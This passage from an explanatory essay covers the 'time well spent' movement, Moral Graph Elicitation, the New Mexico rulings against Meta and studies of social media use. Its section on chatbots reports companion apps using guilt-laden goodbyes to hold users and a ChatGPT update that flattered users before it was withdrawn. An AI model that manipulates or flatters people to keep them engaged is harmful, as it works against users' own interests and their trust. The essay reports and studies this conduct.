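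Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said theirs had ended up in a fair position. This is good evidence that people accept the process, including people whose value did not win, but weaker evidence about the whole graph, since each person judged only a small part of it. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

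The evidence that wisdom rises to the top is weaker. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers hoped for this pattern, but it is one value on one topic. They also report that the graph contained only one small loop, in which people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A. But the graph's 100 links cover at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values, so it had few chances to contain a loop.

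Klingefjord and colleagues concede that GPT-4's stories may bias the result, because a convincing story might persuade people that almost any change is a gain in wisdom. They suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead. GPT-4 also conducted the interviews and drafted the cards, and people may readily accept a thoughtful description of themselves. Having different models interview similar groups would show how much the cards depend on the interviewer.

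It is also unclear whether the process resolved participants' disagreements. Rutt raised the conflict between pro-life and pro-choice views, and Edelman replied that some participants began with "abortion is murder" and within minutes were telling a very different story about what mattered to them. That may well be true, but they had not necessarily changed their minds about abortion. The researchers asked what a chatbot should consider when it advises one girl, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about the law. The process also deliberately filters out ideological statements. One of the paper's illustrations puts the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a criterion about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many believers would endorse the criterion, but some would say it leaves out the authority of their religion, which was the point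 of the rule.

In some disputes, one side has to lose. Klingefjord and colleagues expect these disputes to show up as loops, which they say their process cannot resolve. They suggest voting or using separate models for different groups.

In *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a forum discussion of the institute's work, one participant asks what happens if people hold the wrong values and cannot recognize it. Another asks how the critic, who is also a person, would know. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to overrule the public, but the public could still be wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the graph is limited by the wisdom of the people who contribute to it, but hope that a future AI could propose new links for people to check.

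### Has anyone trained a model on the graph?

A moral graph is meant to guide a model's training. For each conversation, software would identify the context, look up the highest-ranking value for it and rate possible answers by how well they follow that value's card. The model would then learn to give answers that score well. The 2024 paper left this training to later work and includes only a demonstration in which GPT-4, without further training, looks up cards while one of the researchers asks about a child who refuses to take Ritalin.

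*Wise AI*, a funding proposal by Klingefjord, promised a trained model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. The model and the data came out in 2024. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* is a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 that marks which parts of its answers draw on which attentional policy. But the institute trained it on synthetic conversations in which a language model had worked out the relevant policies, rather than on the graph that the 500 Americans made. It has no accompanying paper, and its model page includes no evaluation.

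No one seems to have published a model trained on a moral graph built from public input. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering models by values, still lists the method among ways to define what a model should aim for. So the trial shows that people like the process, but whether they would like the resulting AI is unknown.

### Full-stack alignment

In July 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a broader program with more than 30 researchers. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the full argument in their paper *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people, if the operator's goals don't match what people value. They therefore want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time.

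Their main example is a recommender system whose user wants meaningful connection. The recommender records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each level receives only the number from the level below, so nobody can tell whether the user connected with a friend. Time Well Spent tried to replace the first number. Facebook's use of "meaningful social interactions" as a metric suggests why that was not enough, since the company still judged changes by their effect on the new number.

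Edelman and colleagues blame two common ways of describing what people want. One is preferences, meaning rankings of options, often inferred from choices. A ranking looks the same whether it comes from a value, an impulse, an addiction or pressure from friends. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only the choices people would make with full information or free of addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone then has to decide what counts as full information, which can't be determined from the preferences. Rankings also leave out reasons. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a ranking makes this look like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments the other could answer.

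The other is free text, such as an instruction to "be helpful." That instruction does not specify whether a model should give the answers to a student who asks for them on a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. If a developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the model may start refusing all medical questions. Free text also allows slogans, and after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what a person wanted from what the model suggested and they accepted.

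That last point also counts against Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a model drafts the card and a person approves it. Values cards are also text that a model has to interpret. Edelman told Rutt that he doesn't object to text, but that one needs a theory of what a value is to know how much to write down. So a values card differs from a word like "helpful" only in degree. A card that lists four things to attend to leaves less open to interpretation, but only tests of trained models can show how much less.

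The paper calls its alternative "thick models of value," structured descriptions that specify what counts as a value or a norm. Values cards are one example. Rutt asked how such a structure could avoid building in its designers' own values. Edelman proposed checking that it can express values people already hold and cannot express things that are plainly not values. This would catch a format too narrow or too loose, but somebody still has to decide which things are plainly not values. People would disagree about the rule about the religious leader, for example.

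Comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe their own as "still mostly theoretical," with few existing implementations. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because its outcomes for preferences include people trapped in endless scrolling, which happens now, while its outcomes for thick models are imagined, such as AI agents that negotiate limits on infrastructure projects for the public. Edelman and colleagues leave open whether attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) raise a doubt about value alignment in general, arguing that a general-purpose model can never reach a fully aligned end state because nobody can list all its possible uses. A moral graph built from three questions would have to generalize far beyond those questions.

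### Who would pay for it

None of this gives a company a reason to change, as commenters on the 2016 talk had already objected. One argued that Google's recommendations are bad because they serve advertisers and shareholders, and that more data about users would not help. Rutt made the same point using the example of breakfast cereal. Added sugar set off the kind of arms race that Harris had described among apps, and an executive with stock options and a few years in the job has little reason to stop.

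Edelman replies that the market gives a false picture of people, because it records that parents bought the cereal but not that they regret the cavities. He proposes market intermediaries, organizations that would bargain for large groups of customers and pay companies according to results. In his example, 10,000 people use the chatbot Claude for learning or personal growth, and each pays $20 a month. Through an intermediary, they might each pay $24 if an outside assessor finds that they are learning what they hoped to, and $15 if not. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would then receive $90,000 more a month if the product helps them than if it doesn't.

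This is a better answer than a new metric alone, because it changes what the company earns. But it also gives the company a $90,000 incentive to influence the assessor's score, the same problem as in the bar example but with more money at stake. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure such benefits while resisting manipulation as an open question. When Rutt objected that AI agents would lie about their owners' values to get better deals, Edelman agreed that reputation systems and vouching would be necessary, but said that many others were working on them. He also worries that an intermediary with tens of thousands of customers could become too powerful, and suggests that such organizations should perhaps be nonprofits open to audit. In August 2025 the institute was looking for people to test a social app for its research on the idea.

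## The Center for Humane Technology and its critics

Harris took a different path from Edelman. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. According to the notes for *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, an interview on the podcast Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, Raskin is a designer known for inventing infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever a reader nears the bottom of a page.

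Harris had aimed his slides at designers, but in the arms race he described, persuading one company's designers would achieve little. He testified to Congress in 2019 and 2020, and the Center started a podcast for the public. It also kept training designers through a free online course, which drew 10,000 people in the months after its launch in 2022. With 17 staff and revenue of $3.6 million in 2024, the Center is tiny compared with the companies it criticizes, and it depends heavily on publicity.

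### From The Social Dilemma to AI

Most of that publicity came from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary that 38 million households watched in its first month. The film combines a drama about a teenage boy with interviews of former technology employees, including the Center's founders. In the drama, three men in a control room watch the boy and pick whatever will keep him on his phone. The control room makes a recommender system easy to picture, but it wrongly suggests that somebody intends the result for each user.

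Facebook replied in *What "The Social Dilemma" Gets Wrong* (2020) that its News Feed teams had no incentive to increase time spent. It also said that its 2018 ranking change had cut time spent by 50 million hours a day, but that cut came before the change. Facebook had a stronger case when it complained that the filmmakers had left out people who still worked at the companies and experts who disagreed.

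In their March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin described social media feeds as humanity's first contact with AI and generative AI as its second. The Center for Humane Technology offers "the same diagnosis" for both industries because, it says, similar incentives drive them. Its founders also appear in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached theaters in March 2026. On its page for the film, the Center sets out the seven principles of its AI Roadmap, a program of laws, design standards and social norms.

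One principle, which continues the old critique, is that designing AI to seem human in order to build trust, capture attention or manufacture connection is manipulation. Another is that companies should not extract and sell people's attention. The rest call for safety testing, legal liability, protection of meaningful work, international limits and a balance of power. Most of these would matter even if nobody used a chatbot for longer than they wanted to, so the Center's program now goes beyond the problem it first diagnosed.

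### The New Mexico case

New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, and Raskin testified in the case. The state's lawyer, Linda Singer, presented the engagement critique to the jury in almost the same terms as the campaign. "We know the output is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids," she said, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

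In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. That verdict was about what Meta had told or failed to tell young users. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, as a factory's pollution does. In August he ruled that they were, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement," including in ways that hurt teenagers.

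His reasons are in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Much of the evidence came from inside Meta. A 2020 presentation had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like." In a 2022 presentation, Meta's staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use.

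Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could rank posts differently by asking users more often what they value and by measuring value over the long run instead of in short experiments. Harris had asked for something similar in 2014. Biedscheid accepted that engagement was not the only possible goal.

Yet he ordered no change to the ranking. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable," and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post. He also left autoplay and infinite scroll in place, although he found that many teenagers have great trouble stopping once they start scrolling. One reason was the competition that Harris had called an arms race, since Meta's competitors use the same features and the judge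 had no power over them in this case.

Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. For users under 18, Meta must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default and limit use across Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day. The heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or 145 hours in a 30-day month, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third. It would not affect someone who scrolls for two hours every night and regrets it, and it counts an hour of videos the same as an hour of catching up with a close friend. The judge could order a limit on time spent because minutes are easy to count, but the state had not offered him a similarly easy way to measure time well spent.

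Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the safeguards cover only children in New Mexico and that Meta has said it will appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year compliance period pauses during the appeal. The two awards total $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. New Mexico won a $25 billion penalty in October in a separate case about user data. Experts told Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, that Meta has good grounds to get that penalty reduced.

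### Other trials and rules

The day after the first New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

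Meta has since paid much more to end other cases. In August it settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, more than a quarter of its 2025 profit, over claims that it had hidden social media's harms to young people. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* credits the settlement to a mid-trial change of strategy by the states' lawyers. In the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then did the same. Because settlements produce no ruling on whether a design caused harm, the appeals in the cases that reached a verdict matter more.

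The main legal objection is that a feed's design cannot be separated from what it displays. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026), a longtime critic of Meta also criticizes the verdicts. Techdirt's follow-up, *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argues that lawyers gutted Section 230 without anyone repealing it, by recasting editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. Biedscheid relied on earlier rulings that companies can be liable for design, including a federal appeals court's decision to allow a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Infinite scroll differs from that filter because it keeps people scrolling only if they find the posts worthwhile, whereas the filter was dangerous regardless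 of what anyone posted.

Biedscheid partly accepted this point when he chose his remedies, treating notifications and like counts as less connected to content than autoplay or ranking. In 2025, by contrast, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds for minors stand but blocked its rule on like counts.

Biedscheid thought legislators and regulators should set rules for the whole industry. European regulators have gone further than he did. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender system broke EU law, and suggested TikTok change its basic design. TikTok rejected the finding.

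### Are chatbots built to keep people talking?

The Center lists litigation against Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, as part of its impact. In the best-known case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families, so the claim never went to trial.

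In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how six popular companion apps of this kind responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot replied with something like guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss out. In experiments with adults, such replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. Engagement clearly rose without people getting more of what they value. The study does not establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this, since a model could learn clingy goodbyes from fiction. But the tactics are avoidable, since one of the six apps, which was built for wellness, never used them.

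The evidence about general assistants is more mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but the A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that the winning version had made people more likely to come back each day. They also reported that the head of ChatGPT later set a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

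OpenAI responds in *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and a person may come back every night to be told they are right.

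The companies' business model gives them a better defense. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month costs the company more with every extra hour of conversation, whereas each extra hour on a feed brings in more ad revenue. Advertising weakens this defense. When OpenAI prepared to test ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised not to optimize for time spent. Anthropic said soon afterward that it would keep ads out of Claude because they create an incentive to increase engagement. There is good evidence that at least one major developer has tuned an assistant partly on users' approval and return visits, but little evidence that any has trained one to maximize time spent.

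### The political critics

Quartz argued in 2018 that companies had emptied "time well spent" of meaning by turning it into marketing and screen-time dashboards. Apple announced its Screen Time tool that June, and Google introduced similar tools. A dashboard reports how many minutes someone spent, the measure the campaign wanted to move away from, and doesn't change the apps themselves. Such tools can still help. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app for setting their own limits, and those people cut their use of the targeted apps by about 16%. The app's limits were harder to override than Apple's, which a user can dismiss with a tap, so the result supports limits that take some effort to override more than it supports dashboards.

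The sociology blog Cyborgology objected that the campaign makes individuals responsible for spending their time well. This is a little unfair to Harris, who put the responsibility on designers in his slides and argued mainly that willpower is not enough. The Center now files its guide to controlling one's own technology use under "Legacy Resources." But the objection applies well to the New Mexico court's order. Biedscheid left the ranking alone and relied largely on warnings and educational campaigns to help teenagers and parents recognize problematic use. This leaves families to cope with features that he had found to be very hard to resist.

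In *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020), Maria Farrell criticized how technology executives who have a moral awakening are promptly treated as authorities on the industry they helped build, while activists who had warned about it for years struggle for money and attention. The best reply is that insiders know things outsiders cannot. New Mexico's case, for example, drew on Meta's own documents and the testimony of Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director there. That justifies listening to insiders about what happened inside their companies, but it does not make them the best people to decide what should happen next, nor does it answer Farrell's objection that activists struggle for money and attention.

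Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made the most far-reaching criticism. They argued in *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself* (2018) that humane design leaves a few companies in control and can even serve their interests, because a platform may earn more from fewer but more valuable minutes of users' time. The sharp rise in Facebook's ad prices in late 2017 is consistent with this argument. They wanted democratic control over technology instead of better-intentioned designers.

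The Center has moved some way toward its critics. In its AI principles, it supports legal liability for companies and opposes letting a handful of companies or governments decide the future of AI. But it still asks mainly for regulation rather than different owners. The critics explain why companies choose engagement better than they explain what should replace it. A change of owners would remove the pressure to sell ads, as Couchsurfing's reliance on contributions once did, but a user-owned feed would still need a way to rank posts.

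### Do people feel better when they quit?

A different objection is that the harm is much smaller than the Center and the courts suppose. Techdirt argues that the addiction verdicts rest on a scientific premise that experts keep rejecting. In New Mexico, an expert for the state used a state survey to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. He adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded. Students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. But unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more, and no adjustment can fully rule that out.

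Randomized trials avoid this problem by choosing at random who quits. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 1,700 American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who quit spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 standard deviations).

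Two much larger trials, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, took place before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compares people who quit for six weeks with people who quit for only the first of those weeks. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, quitting Facebook improved scores by 0.060 standard deviations and quitting Instagram by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

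These gains are small, and they count against any claim that social media makes the typical adult miserable. But a small average gain can include large gains for a few people. If six people in a hundred improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average gain would also be 0.06 standard deviations. The participants were adults, so the trials provide no direct evidence about 14-year-olds. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which is some reason to expect larger effects among teenage girls, but researchers would have to test that on teenagers. The participants also knew whether they had quit, and people who expect to feel better may report that they do.

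The trials also don't measure addiction, because a person can be unable to stop doing something that barely affects their mood. *Digital Addiction* comes closer to measuring it. Besides studying the limits, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants to cut back, and found that they kept using their phones less after the payments ended, as one would expect if phone use is a habit. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but it supports Harris's claim that people often use these products more than they would choose to.

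All of these trials also remove one person from a network while their friends stay on it. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that, on average, American college students wanted $59 to quit TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to quit together. Someone who quits alone loses touch with friends, and that loss offsets part of any benefit. Researchers would have to randomize whole schools instead of individual students to find out what would happen if everyone's feed changed.
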